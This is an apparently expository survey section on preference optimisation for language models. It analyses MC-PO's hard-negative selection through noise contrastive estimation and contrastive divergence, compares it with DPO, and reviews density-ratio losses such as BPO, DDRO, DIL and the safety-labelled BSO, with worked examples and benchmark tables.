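If rejected responses act as noise samples, noise contrastive estimation should help developers decide which ones to use and how many. The usual advice is to choose noise that resembles the data. Zhuotong Chen and colleagues used this idea to build a training method called MC-PO, which favours rejected responses with a high implicit reward under the current policy. The selection rule comes from contrastive divergence, which Hinton introduced in 2002 as a method for fitting unnormalised models.

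### Contrastive divergence

In the likelihood derivation of DPO, the gradient for a chosen response y_w is

−∇r̂(x, y_w) + E[∇r̂(x, y)]

Here E averages over the fitted model p_θ, which is proportional to μ · exp(r̂), and μ is the distribution the rejected responses are sampled from. Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so the first term raises the reward of the chosen response and the second lowers the reward of responses that are likely under the model. The second term is hard to compute because we can't sample from p_θ directly.

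Contrastive divergence draws approximate samples from p_θ using a Markov chain, a sequence of items in which each depends only on the one before. The rule for moving along the chain ensures that if the current item is a sample from p_θ, so is the next. A chain started anywhere would eventually produce samples from p_θ, but this could take many steps. Contrastive divergence starts at a data item, which should already be fairly likely under a good model, and often stops after a single step.

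Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues (2024), in *On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence*, showed that ranking NCE is a special case of contrastive divergence. The sampling step starts at the data item, draws L noise items, and picks one of the L + 1 items with probability proportional to its density under the model divided by its density under the noise. Averaging the contrastive divergence gradient over all possible picks gives exactly the ranking NCE gradient with L noise items.

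### How MC-PO picks a response

For language models, the ratio p_θ / μ is proportional to exp(r̂), so the weights are a softmax of the implicit rewards:

w_i = exp(r̂(x, y_i)) / Σ_j exp(r̂(x, y_j))

MC-PO starts with a prompt, its chosen response and a set of rejected candidates, which the dataset normally supplies. It computes each response's implicit reward under the current policy, converts the rewards into weights and uses them to sample one response. The policy then takes a training step on the chosen and sampled responses as an ordinary DPO pair. The weights change as the policy does, so the same prompt can get a different rejected response on the next pass.

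Suppose a prompt has three rejected candidates, D, E and F, with the following invented log density ratios.

| | Chosen | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the density ratio (policy over reference) | +20 | +10 | −30 | −80 |
| Implicit reward for β = 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Weight for β = 0.01 | 35% | 31% | 21% | 13% |
| Weight for β = 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

With β at 0.01, as in all the MC-PO experiments, D is the most likely draw among the rejected candidates. The loss for that pair is −log σ(0.2 − 0.1), or 0.64, and the σ factor in the gradient is 0.48. For F, the factor would be 0.27. If the draw selects the chosen response itself, the two rewards cancel and the policy does not change. The published algorithm allows this, but the paper treats MC-PO as identical to other selection rules when only one rejected candidate exists, which suggests that the implementation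 leaves out the chosen response.

MC-PO favours hard negatives less strongly than the term "hard negative" suggests. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all weights are equal and MC-PO picks at random. With β at 0.01, the weights become very unequal only when the log ratios differ by hundreds.

### What the theory supports

The link to contrastive divergence does not justify replacing random rejected responses with hard ones in the DPO loss. One step of contrastive divergence, averaged over which candidate it picks, is the same as ranking NCE with L random candidates. Picking a single candidate gives a noisier estimate of the same gradient, but the gradient then involves only one rejected response instead of L.

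MC-PO also departs from this estimate. Contrastive divergence would use the gradient −∇r̂(x, y_w) + ∇r̂(x, y_z), where y_z is the drawn response. The DPO loss multiplies this gradient by σ(r̂(x, y_z) − r̂(x, y_w)), which is larger for hard responses, so MC-PO favours them both when it draws a response and when it weights the gradient. In the example, ranking NCE gives D about 2.5 times the weight of F, while MC-PO gives D 4.3 times the weight of F on average.

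We can work out what this does to the learned reward. Suppose the chosen response comes from the tilted distribution t and the candidates come from π_ref, and let ρ_i be the true density ratio t / π_ref of response i. Within a set, the chance that response i is the chosen one is proportional to ρ_i. MC-PO then draws response j with a weight proportional to exp(r̂_j), and the loss scales the update by exp(r̂_j) / [exp(r̂_i) + exp(r̂_j)]. Updates that favour i over j balance those that favour j over i when

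ρ_i · exp(2 r̂_j) = ρ_j · exp(2 r̂_i)

For any number of candidates, the solution is r̂ = ½ log(t / π_ref) + c(x), half the correct reward. In the earlier three-response example with β at 1, the policy gives C a probability of 45% instead of 57%. The reward is also halved if a labeller picks the best response in the set by the Luce rule. If the draw excludes the chosen response, the learned reward is correct with one candidate but approaches half the correct value as the set grows.

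Ranking NCE avoids this error by subtracting the log density of the noise actually used. If the rejected responses come from p_θ itself, this correction replaces the σ factor with a constant ½. Olmin and colleagues prove that the expected gradient is then J/(J + 1) times the maximum likelihood gradient, where J is the number of noise items. They conclude that noise should resemble the current model rather than the data. In a test with five-dimensional Gaussians, noise that tracked the model during training gave better results than noise drawn from the data distribution itself. The theoretical case for hard negatives is therefore good, but it depends on the correction, which MC-PO omits.

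The omission may do little harm in practice. The policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β), so halving the reward has the same effect as doubling β, and a developer can compensate by tuning β. But the MC-PO experiments used the same β for every method, so part of any difference from DPO could come from a weaker tilt away from π_ref. The size of this effect is unclear because real datasets rarely label the same set of responses more than once and training stops early.

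### MC-PO against DPO

Zhuotong Chen and colleagues trained two fine-tuned models, Mistral-7B-SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from various models. They used the top response as the chosen one, discarded the second to reduce label noise, and kept the other five as candidate rejected responses. For a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they generated six new responses per prompt, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model picked the best. DPO used a rejected response drawn at random from the same candidates.

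OnMC-PO, the online version, generates new responses with the current policy at the start of each third of training. The table shows win rates against GPT-4, as judged by a Mistral model, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Model and test | DPO | MC-PO | OnMC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-SFT, AlpacaEval 2 | 25.07 ± 6.81 | 30.86 ± 0.91 | 30.52 ± 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT, Arena-Hard | 42.01 ± 11.88 | 52.75 ± 2.00 | 52.90 ± 0.53 |
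| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, AlpacaEval 2 | 33.74 ± 2.51 | 35.84 ± 0.31 | 39.70 ± 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, Arena-Hard | 60.25 ± 2.12 | 63.77 ± 0.81 | 64.21 ± 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 64.22 ± 1.01 | 66.90 ± 0.74 | 72.63 ± 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 75.88 ± 0.79 | 76.71 ± 0.24 | 77.71 ± 0.85 |

MC-PO beat DPO in all six comparisons, and its results varied less between runs. The gains on Llama-3.1-8B-SFT were modest, at 2.1 and 3.5 points, and DPO's scores varied by more than 2 points between runs. The gains were also small for the Instruct model on Arena-Hard, where another method, CPO, did better than MC-PO. The researchers attribute this to the candidates, which all came from one model and were too similar for the selection to matter much. MC-PO takes about 30% longer to train than DPO because it has to score all the candidates. More steps of the Markov chain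 would increase the training time further, although the researchers call a single step "typically suboptimal".

The researchers also tried always taking the candidate with the highest or lowest weight. The lowest-weight rule gave poor and unstable results. The highest-weight rule did about as well as sampling when there were five candidates, and both rules did worse as the researchers removed the better-ranked candidates. Contrastive divergence predicts that sampling should beat the highest-weight rule, which it didn't clearly do with five candidates, so the benefit probably comes from the harder responses and not from a more accurate gradient. Removing candidates changed both their number and their quality, so this test can't separate their effects.

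### The online version

The case for OnMC-PO rests on a proof that the estimated gradient of log Z_θ(x) is unbiased if the chosen response comes from p_θ. The proof is correct, but it covers only that term of the gradient, which has two. If the chosen response were an ordinary sample from p_θ, the two terms would cancel exactly on average and the policy would learn nothing. The policy learns because a judge picks the best of six responses, but this selection means the chosen response is no longer a sample from p_θ, as the proof assumes it is.

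Online DPO and OnMC-PO both train on new responses from the policy, but online DPO picks rejected responses at random, so comparing them isolates the effect of the selection rule. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both scored 72.63 on AlpacaEval 2, so the whole gain over offline training on that benchmark came from the new responses. On Arena-Hard, OnMC-PO improved on offline DPO with a score of 77.71, while online DPO did worse than offline DPO, scoring 73.28.

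*What Matters in Data for DPO?* explains when rejected responses from the current policy should help. It analyses training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the policy generates the rejected ones. When β is small, the σ factor in the DPO gradient is close to ½ for every pair. The push against the rejected responses is then proportional to the average of ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) over the policy's own output, which is always zero because the policy's probabilities sum to one. This leaves the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, multiplied by β/2, plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. This is the language-model counterpart of Olmin and colleagues' result that one noise sample from the model gives half the maximum likelihood gradient.

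The paper tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and prompts from UltraFeedback. This form of online DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. With prompts from Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0% and 18.7%. Rejected responses from the policy therefore add little when they replace all the others. In a separate test, however, mixing 10% of such responses into a fixed dataset raised the score from 34.5% to 39.4%. The gain was only about 2 points when the chosen responses were of low quality.

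### The number of rejected responses

Zhuotong Chen and colleagues also varied M, the number of rejected responses that the loss compares with the chosen one at once, for Llama-3.1-8B-SFT.

| Selection and test | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, AlpacaEval 2 | 33.74 | 33.73 | 34.36 |
| MC-PO, AlpacaEval 2 | 35.84 | 36.73 | 37.40 |
| Random, Arena-Hard | 60.25 | 61.53 | 61.16 |
| MC-PO, Arena-Hard | 63.77 | 64.53 | 66.16 |

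Extra random responses raised the scores by about a point or less. This fits Ma and Collins's finding that a few noise items are enough when the dataset is large. With MC-PO's selection, going from one response to three added 1.6 and 2.4 points. Running DPO on separate pairs, each matching the chosen response with one rejected response, quadrupled the training time and scored only 34.18 and 59.62.

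InfoNCA's MT-bench score rose with the number of responses per prompt, but its win rate on the original AlpacaEval did not rise steadily. Huayu Chen and colleagues report 90.7% with two responses, 90.2% with three and 92.4% with four. On the same test, DPO scored 90.6% when trained on a single pair, 90.3% on all six pairs of the four responses, and 91.6% on the three pairs that include the best response. In the other three pairs, the chosen response is not the best one available, which may cancel the benefit of the extra comparisons.

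Using more negatives can also reduce performance. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies DPO to models that process images and text, using altered or mismatched images as negatives. Performance peaked at three negatives, and using five lowered the score on HallusionBench, a test of false claims about images. The paper suggests that the additional negatives were redundant or of low quality.

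### Near-duplicates

A rejected response can resemble the chosen one without being a useful comparison. Zhuotong Chen and colleagues made such responses by swapping two random tokens in each chosen response, then added them to the Nectar candidates. The table gives the win rates of Llama-3.1-8B-SFT after training.

| Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Always the swapped copy (DPO) | 1.08 | 3.17 |
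| Random candidate (DPO) | 23.62 | 50.51 |
| MC-PO's selection | 28.98 | 58.09 |

Training with DPO on the swapped copies ruined the model. MC-PO did better than random selection, but it still scored 6.9 and 5.7 points lower than with the clean candidates.

Making noise from the data can be valid. Conditional NCE, an extension of the method, creates each noise item by altering a data item. According to *Contrastive Divergence Learning is a Time Reversal Adversarial Game* (2020), contrastive divergence is an adaptive version of conditional NCE in which the noise keeps changing so that the classification stays difficult. Swapping two random tokens is symmetric, meaning that the original is as likely to become the altered copy as the reverse. The noise densities therefore cancel, and the classifier can compare the model's log-probabilities directly.

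DPO instead compares log ratios to the reference model. The reference model already assigns much higher probability to normal word order, but dividing by its probabilities removes that difference from the score. The policy can lower the loss only by favouring normal word order more strongly than the reference model does. The pairs contain no information about which content is better. The two responses also share almost all their tokens, so training can easily lower the probability of both.

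The researchers say that MC-PO avoids the swapped copies because it selects responses by their log-probabilities. But the algorithm's weights depend on the ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's, and a garbled sentence is improbable under both, so this ratio need not be low. A likelier explanation is that training pushes down the copies' implicit reward, which lowers their weights, so MC-PO picks them less often.

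### Conflicting evidence on harder pairs

Findings published in 2025 conflict on whether harder pairs are better, partly because researchers measure hardness differently. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* supports using hard pairs. Its method ranks pairs by the gap in implicit reward under a separate, already aligned model and keeps the 10% with the smallest gaps. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model then trains on this subset. The evaluation uses length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 results for four preference datasets.

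| Dataset | Smallest gaps (10%) | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

The hard subset beat a random one by about a point each time and at least roughly matched the full dataset. The paper justifies the selection by noting that DPO's σ factor is larger for small gaps. It sets negative gaps aside as undesirable, but the ranking keeps them and places the most negative first. Implicit rewards often misrank a quarter of the pairs in a dataset, so the selected 10% may consist mostly of pairs in which the selecting model gives the rejected response the higher implicit reward.

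*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In experiments with four models on UltraFeedback, training on difficult examples, identified by their high validation loss, lowered the overall win rate by 9.4%. Under DPO, a high loss on a pair means a small or negative reward gap, so the two papers select similar pairs. They may disagree because difficulty depends on the model, and a pair that an aligned model misranks may not be too difficult for the model being trained.

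In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured hardness with an external reward model and found that rejected responses can be too hard or too easy. They generated 200 responses per prompt and picked seven, ranging from the lowest reward to the highest. They then used DPO to train four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of the 21 possible pairings, which gave 84 policies. The best results usually came from a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean reward and a rejected one two below. This pairing gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-corrected win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than pairing the highest with the lowest. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.63%, and the training loss hardly fell in similarly close pairings.

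The lowest-reward responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy, as we would expect from the density-chasm problem. The rejected response's exact position in the reward distribution matters less than the headline result suggests. In practice, Yao Xiao and colleagues reject the lowest-reward response of five random ones, and the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. With this rule, drawing more responses to find a higher-reward one to use as the chosen response improved the policy up to a point, but it did not help under the usual rule of pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest.

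The quality of the chosen response seems to matter more than either kind of hardness. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. Training with the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 36.5%. The score fell to 33.6% when the second-best response replaced the worst as the rejected one, and to 25.8% when the second-worst replaced the best as the chosen one.

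*HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) draws one rejected response with a probability that rises with its estimated external reward. On Anthropic's human comparisons, this increased the reward margin between the preferred response and its closest rival by 89% over DPO and other methods, but the rewards of the generated responses were only comparable. The larger margin is weaker evidence than better responses would be, because the loss is designed to maximise that margin.

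### When a hard negative is a good response

In exact NCE, a noise sample may be an excellent response, because the reference model sometimes writes one and the density ratio accounts for how often it does. Selecting for hardness makes good responses more common among the negatives than in the reference model's output, so the ratio no longer accounts for them correctly. The halved reward in MC-PO results from this mismatch.

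Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the implicit reward ranks the better response higher in 80% of pairs, with independent errors. The reward and the label then disagree on 26% of pairs. The reward is wrong in 18% of all pairs and the label in 8%, so 31% of the labels in these hardest pairs are wrong. If the reward's accuracy rises to 95%, that share rises to 68%. Hard negatives therefore require more caution as the model improves, because a growing share of its apparent mistakes are labelling errors.

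Zhuotong Chen and colleagues discard Nectar's second-ranked responses, which is a simple precaution against penalising good responses. Zou and colleagues describe an extension of their method for prompts with several valid responses. Sampling rejected responses instead of always taking the hardest candidate also limits how often training penalises the same good response. The risk is lowest when something other than a preference judgement shows that the rejected response is wrong, as with a mathematics problem whose answer developers can check.

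## Other ways of estimating the same ratios

Both forms of NCE learn a density ratio by training a classifier with the logistic loss. Statisticians have other losses for estimating density ratios, and since 2025 several papers have used them to build alternatives to DPO. These methods also differ in which two distributions they compare, which largely determines the policy they converge to.

### A family of losses

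Suppose we want the ratio r⋆(y) = p(y) / q(y) and have samples from both p and q. Take any strictly convex function h, called the generator. The Bregman divergence between the true ratio r⋆ and an estimate r is

B(r⋆, r) = h(r⋆) − h(r) − h′(r) · (r⋆ − r)

This is the height of the curve h at r⋆ above the tangent line drawn at r. It is never negative and is zero only when r equals r⋆. Now average it over q. The unknown ratio appears only in a constant and in the product q · r⋆, which is p, so what remains to minimise is

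E_q[h′(r) · r − h(r)] − E_p[h′(r)]

We can estimate both averages from samples. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2012 result by Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, who showed that several older estimators belong to this family. The table gives three of these estimators, without constants in the losses.

| Estimator | Generator h(r) | Loss |
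|---|---|---|
| Logistic | r log r − (1 + r) log(1 + r) | E_q[log(1 + r)] + E_p[log(1 + 1/r)] |
| KLIEP | r log r − r | E_q[r] − E_p[log r] |
| LSIF | (r − 1)² | E_q[r²] − 2 E_p[r] |

KLIEP stands for Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, and LSIF for least-squares importance fitting. The logistic row is binary NCE with one noise item per data item.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough r, all three losses have their minimum at the true ratio, but they penalise errors differently. The penalty for estimating a ratio of 4 as 2 is 0.22 with the logistic generator, 0.77 with KLIEP and 4 with LSIF. Estimating a ratio of 1/4 as 1/2, also wrong by a factor of two, gives a penalty between 0.05 and 0.08 with each of them. LSIF therefore penalises errors most heavily on items that are much more common under p than under q.

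### BPO: the odds that a result would reverse

Kim and colleagues apply this family to preference pairs in a method called Bregman preference optimisation (BPO). They compare two distributions over labelled pairs: the recorded comparisons, and the same comparisons with the labels swapped. The ratio of the second to the first is the odds that a repeat of the comparison would reverse its result:

R_data = P(y_l beats y_w | x) / P(y_w beats y_l | x)

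Their Proposition 1 connects these odds to DPO's optimal policy π⋆:

π⋆(y_w | x) / π⋆(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] · [P(y_w beats y_l | x) / P(y_l beats y_w | x)]^(1/β)

In the three-response example, C beats A four times out of five, so the odds are 4 to 1. The reference model is uniform, so with β at 1 the optimal policy makes C four times as likely as A. The ratios for all pairs determine the whole policy, because its probabilities sum to one. The proposition still relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which guarantees that the odds for different pairs are consistent with each other.

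Write u for the gap between the implicit rewards, r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l). The policy's version of the ratio is R_θ = exp(−u). We can't compute R_data for a pair that someone labelled once, but we don't need to. Swapping the labels turns a recorded comparison into a sample from the other distribution, and turns R_θ into 1/R_θ. The BPO loss is therefore the average over the recorded pairs of

h′(R_θ) · R_θ − h(R_θ) − h′(1/R_θ)

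Half the logistic generator gives log(1 + exp(−u)), the DPO loss. KLIEP gives exp(−u) − u, and LSIF gives exp(−2u) − 2 exp(u), up to a constant. Kim and colleagues prove that every generator leads to the same policy as DPO if the data cover all pairs and the policy has enough capacity. For C against A, the KLIEP loss is lowest where 0.8 · (exp(−u) + 1) equals 0.2 · (exp(u) + 1), which is at u = log 4, as for DPO.

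BPO thus differs from methods such as SquaredPO, which replace the KL penalty and so change the optimal policy. The generator affects only the route to the optimum, through the weight that each pair receives in the gradient. For training, Kim and colleagues recommend a family of generators called scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), whose weight is

W = (R_θ^(λ+1) + R_θ^(−λ)) / 4

Setting λ to 0 gives KLIEP and setting it to 1 gives LSIF, each divided by a constant so that training starts with the same weight as in DPO. At λ = −0.5 the loss is exp(−u/2), an exponential loss like the one Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed for NCE when data and noise are far apart.

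| Gap between implicit rewards (u) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 (exponential) | 1.36 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| SBA, λ = 0 (KLIEP) | 2.10 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| SBA, λ = 1 (LSIF) | 13.7 | 0.50 | 1.85 | 13.7 |

As the margin widens, the gradient weight DPO gives a pair shrinks, while KLIEP's stays constant and LSIF's grows. With one label per pair, the KLIEP and LSIF losses fall without limit as the margin grows, so they make DPO's problem of infinite rewards worse.

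In practice, clipping limits this problem. Kim and colleagues found that very small ratios caused large gradients, so they clipped R_θ at a minimum of 0.01 in their dialogue experiments. Because an ordinary clipping operation passes no gradient beyond its boundary, training stops widening a pair's gap once it reaches log 100, or about 4.6. This gives each pair a ceiling, much as IPO gives it a target, and the ceiling may account for some of BPO's benefit.

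### What BPO's results show

For dialogue, Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's human comparisons and used GPT-4 to compare its responses with the dataset's preferred ones. DPO won 48.5% of the time, and SBA with its best λ, 1.2, won 57.0%. SBA's output was also more varied, with an entropy of 3.01 compared with 2.80 for DPO. Other extensions of DPO in the comparison usually lost variety when they raised the win rate.

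These win rates come from 100 test prompts, so chance alone can move each by 4 or 5 points. Rescaling the loss seems to have mattered more than replacing the logistic generator. Plain KLIEP scored 48.5% and plain LSIF 50.5%, while their SBA versions scored 53.5% and 56.5%. The SBA versions differ only in dividing the KLIEP loss by 4 and the LSIF loss by 8, which doesn't change the ratio being estimated.

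The gap was wider on Reddit summaries with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model, where BPO won 61.0% of comparisons with the preferred summaries and DPO won 47.0%. This experiment used λ = −0.5, which had done no better than DPO on dialogue.

The best-known result comes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on a version of UltraFeedback.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
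|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |
| BPO applied to SimPO | 55.9% | 51.5% | 38.0% |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin. The 55.9% comes from using this score in the BPO loss, with λ = −0.5 and clipping on both sides, so the fair comparison is with SimPO, where the gain is 2.2 points. On Arena-Hard, the 95% interval for BPO runs from 35.5% to 39.7% and includes SimPO's score. The result supports the exponential loss as a modest improvement for a model of this size, but it is not evidence for estimating ratios to a reference model, because SimPO's score contains no such ratio. With the ordinary DPO score, BPO raised a Mistral-7B model's length-corrected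 win rate from 15.1% to 19.1%.

### DDRO: rejected responses over preferred ones

BPO requires pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (DDRO; Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) uses unpaired data, with one collection of responses that people approved of, drawn from a distribution p₊, and another of responses that they did not, drawn from p₋. DDRO estimates the ratio p₋ / p₊, with the goal of making the policy equal to p₊.

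To express this ratio through the policy, DDRO assumes that the reference model is a mixture of the two:

π_ref = t · p₊ + (1 − t) · p₋

where t is the share of preferred responses and is the same for every prompt. Dividing by p₊ and rearranging gives p₋ / p₊ = (π_ref / p₊ − t) / (1 − t). Putting the policy in the place of p₊ gives a trainable ratio, which DDRO fits with the logistic generator. With t at 1/2 and ρ standing for π_θ / π_ref, the loss is, up to a constant, −log ρ for a preferred response and −log(2 − ρ) for a rejected one. The first term is supervised fine-tuning. The second lowers the probability of rejected responses, and becomes infinite if the policy makes one of them twice as likely as the reference model does.

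The mixture assumption holds exactly when both responses in every pair come from the reference model. Each comparison then adds one winner and one loser, so t is 1/2. The assumption is less plausible when users approve or disapprove of responses separately, which is the kind of data unpaired methods are meant for. Users approve of most answers to an easy question but may not approve of most answers to a hard one, so t would vary with the prompt. The assumption also fails if other models wrote the responses, as in UltraFeedback, which DDRO's experiments use.

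Higuchi and Suzuki prove that DDRO is consistent without assuming a model of human preferences. The expected squared distance between the learned policy and p₊ is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. One shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller collection, and the other is zero if the policy can represent p₊. The constant contains 1/m², where m is the smallest nonzero probability that p₊ assigns to a response. A response with a log-probability of −42 makes this factor about 10^36, so the bound guarantees eventual convergence but gives no useful guarantee for datasets of a realistic size.

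DDRO does no better than DPO on the example that the same paper uses against DPO, a cycle of preferences with equal win rates that no Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce. If the reference model is uniform, each response wins half its comparisons overall, so the winners have the same distribution as the reference model and the policy does not change. The same happens under DPO when all three comparisons are equally common.

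The experiments also use a different loss from the one in the theorem. Training with the original loss produced sudden spikes in the gradient, so Higuchi and Suzuki replaced each logistic term ℓ with log σ(ℓ), which changes the optimum. In the three-response example with t at 1/2, setting the derivative of the new loss to zero puts A at 2%, B at 33% and C at 64%, whereas p₊ puts C at 44%. The smoothed loss exaggerates the difference between winners and losers, which may well be useful, but the consistency theorem no longer applies.

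The experiments used three Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and LLaMA 7B. On UltraFeedback data with the pairing removed, DDRO beat DPO in 13 of 20 comparisons and tied one. Its clearest advantage was on AlpacaEval, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the judge.

| AlpacaEval win rate | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired data, DPO | 57.9% | 58.9% | 58.0% | 55.6% |
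| Paired data, DDRO | 66.1% | 67.0% | 64.1% | 59.7% |
| Unpaired data, KTO | 73.6% | 72.1% | 73.4% | 66.4% |
| Unpaired data, DDRO | 58.4% | 57.4% | 59.9% | 52.8% |

On the unpaired dataset, KTO led DDRO by about 14 to 15 points, which the paper calls slight. DDRO had the best score for all four models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Several other tests are not very informative, because the Pythia models scored about 25%, roughly chance level, on a four-choice knowledge test and solved at most 3% of school mathematics problems. KTO's learning rate was ten times DDRO's, which may also have affected the comparison.

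### DIL: chosen responses over a substitute for the reference

DIL, the loss that Xiao and colleagues derive from imitation learning, has the same stated aim as DDRO. It fits the ratio π_chosen / π_ref, which makes the optimal policy equal to π_chosen. It needs no partition function because π_ref times this ratio is already normalised. With half the LSIF generator, the loss would be the average of −π_θ / π_ref over the chosen responses plus half the average of (π_θ / π_ref)² over samples from the reference model.

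In training, the rejected responses take the place of the reference samples:

−π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) + ½ · [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]²

Xiao and colleagues say that they could have used the chosen and rejected responses together, but preferred the rejected ones because they wanted to lower their probability. When both responses come from the reference model, the two sets together are distributed exactly like the reference model, so using both would have kept the stated target. Using only the rejected responses instead estimates the ratio of chosen to rejected. In the three-response example, this ratio is 3.62 times as high for C as for A, compared with 1.90 times when both sets are used. The exponentiated rewards differ by a factor of 4, so using only the rejected responses moves DIL away from imitation and happens to bring it close to the Bradley–Terry reward.

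It also brings back the problem of normalisation. Multiplying the uniform reference model by the chosen-to-rejected ratios gives values that sum to 1.14 rather than 1, so no policy can match them. The best available policy then depends on the generator, even with unlimited data. LSIF gives C 57.0%, KLIEP 54.1% and the logistic generator 53.1%.

In the training curves for Mistral-7B, the chosen responses lost less probability under DIL than under DPO or SimPO. The weights in the gradient may help explain this. If both log density ratios have fallen to −2, the LSIF loss gives a weight of 0.14 to raising the chosen response's log-probability and 0.02 to lowering the rejected one's, whereas DPO weights the two equally.

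Xiao and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback. These are some of the results for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

| | Before | DPO | SimPO | DIL (LSIF) | DIL (KLIEP) | DIL (logistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 49.4 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 41.3 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.0 | 47.4 |
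| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 46.2 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 49.7 | 49.0 |

DIL improved on the starting model in tests where DPO made it worse, most clearly on GSM8K. Much of DIL's lead over DPO therefore comes from avoiding this damage, as NCA's did on Mixtral. For Mistral-7B, DIL with LSIF had the best score on four of six tests, but KTO beat it on GSM8K by 36.6 to 32.2. No generator was best in every case. On human preference data with Pythia-2.8B, DIL's responses beat the chosen responses in 60.3% of comparisons for summaries and 65.0% for dialogue, compared with 57.6% and 59.4% for DPO.

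### Consistent for which target?

The policies below are the optima for the three-response example, assuming unlimited data and a policy that can set every probability separately. Both responses in each pair come from the uniform reference model, and β is 1 for methods that use it.

| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPO with any generator, including DPO | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 |
| DDRO, loss in the theorem | 0.230 | 0.333 | 0.437 |
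| DDRO, loss in the experiments | 0.022 | 0.333 | 0.644 |
| DIL, stated target | 0.230 | 0.333 | 0.437 |
| DIL, LSIF loss with rejected responses | 0.141 | 0.289 | 0.570 |

DDRO's consistency theorem does not make it a better method than DPO, because consistency guarantees only that a method approaches its own target, which may not be the policy we want. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO converges to the reward-tilted distribution and DDRO to the distribution of winners, so neither is consistent for the other's target. If preferences do not follow that model, DDRO's target still exists, whereas DPO's result depends on which pairs the dataset contains. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses shares this advantage of DDRO and needs no assumption about mixtures or rejected responses.

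The winners' distribution is also a modest target, since it gives a response at most twice its probability under the reference model. DPO can sharpen the policy further with a small β, but the theoretical versions of DDRO and DIL have no such setting. Kim and colleagues make the related point that rejected responses enter DDRO's loss but do not help define its target.

### Safety labels, tokens and turns

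Three papers from 2026 apply ratio estimation to richer data than whole responses with a single preference label. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, add safety. Their data record which response is more helpful and, separately, whether each one is unsafe (s = 1) or safe (s = 0). They subtract a penalty m from the reward of every unsafe response, which changes BPO's ratio to

R_θ = exp(−u − m · (s_w − s_l))

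With the logistic generator, this gives the loss of SafeDPO, an earlier method. Its developers had added the safety margin as a heuristic, and the derivation shows which reward that margin corresponds to.

A large m makes this loss unstable, so BSO first edits the data. It swaps the labels when the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, and it drops pairs in which both responses are unsafe. It then uses a moderate m in the loss. The safe response now wins every pair that contains one safe and one unsafe response, so no finite gap between their implicit rewards is optimal, whatever m is. The proof that BSO recovers the optimal safe policy applies to the original data and does not carry over to the edited data.

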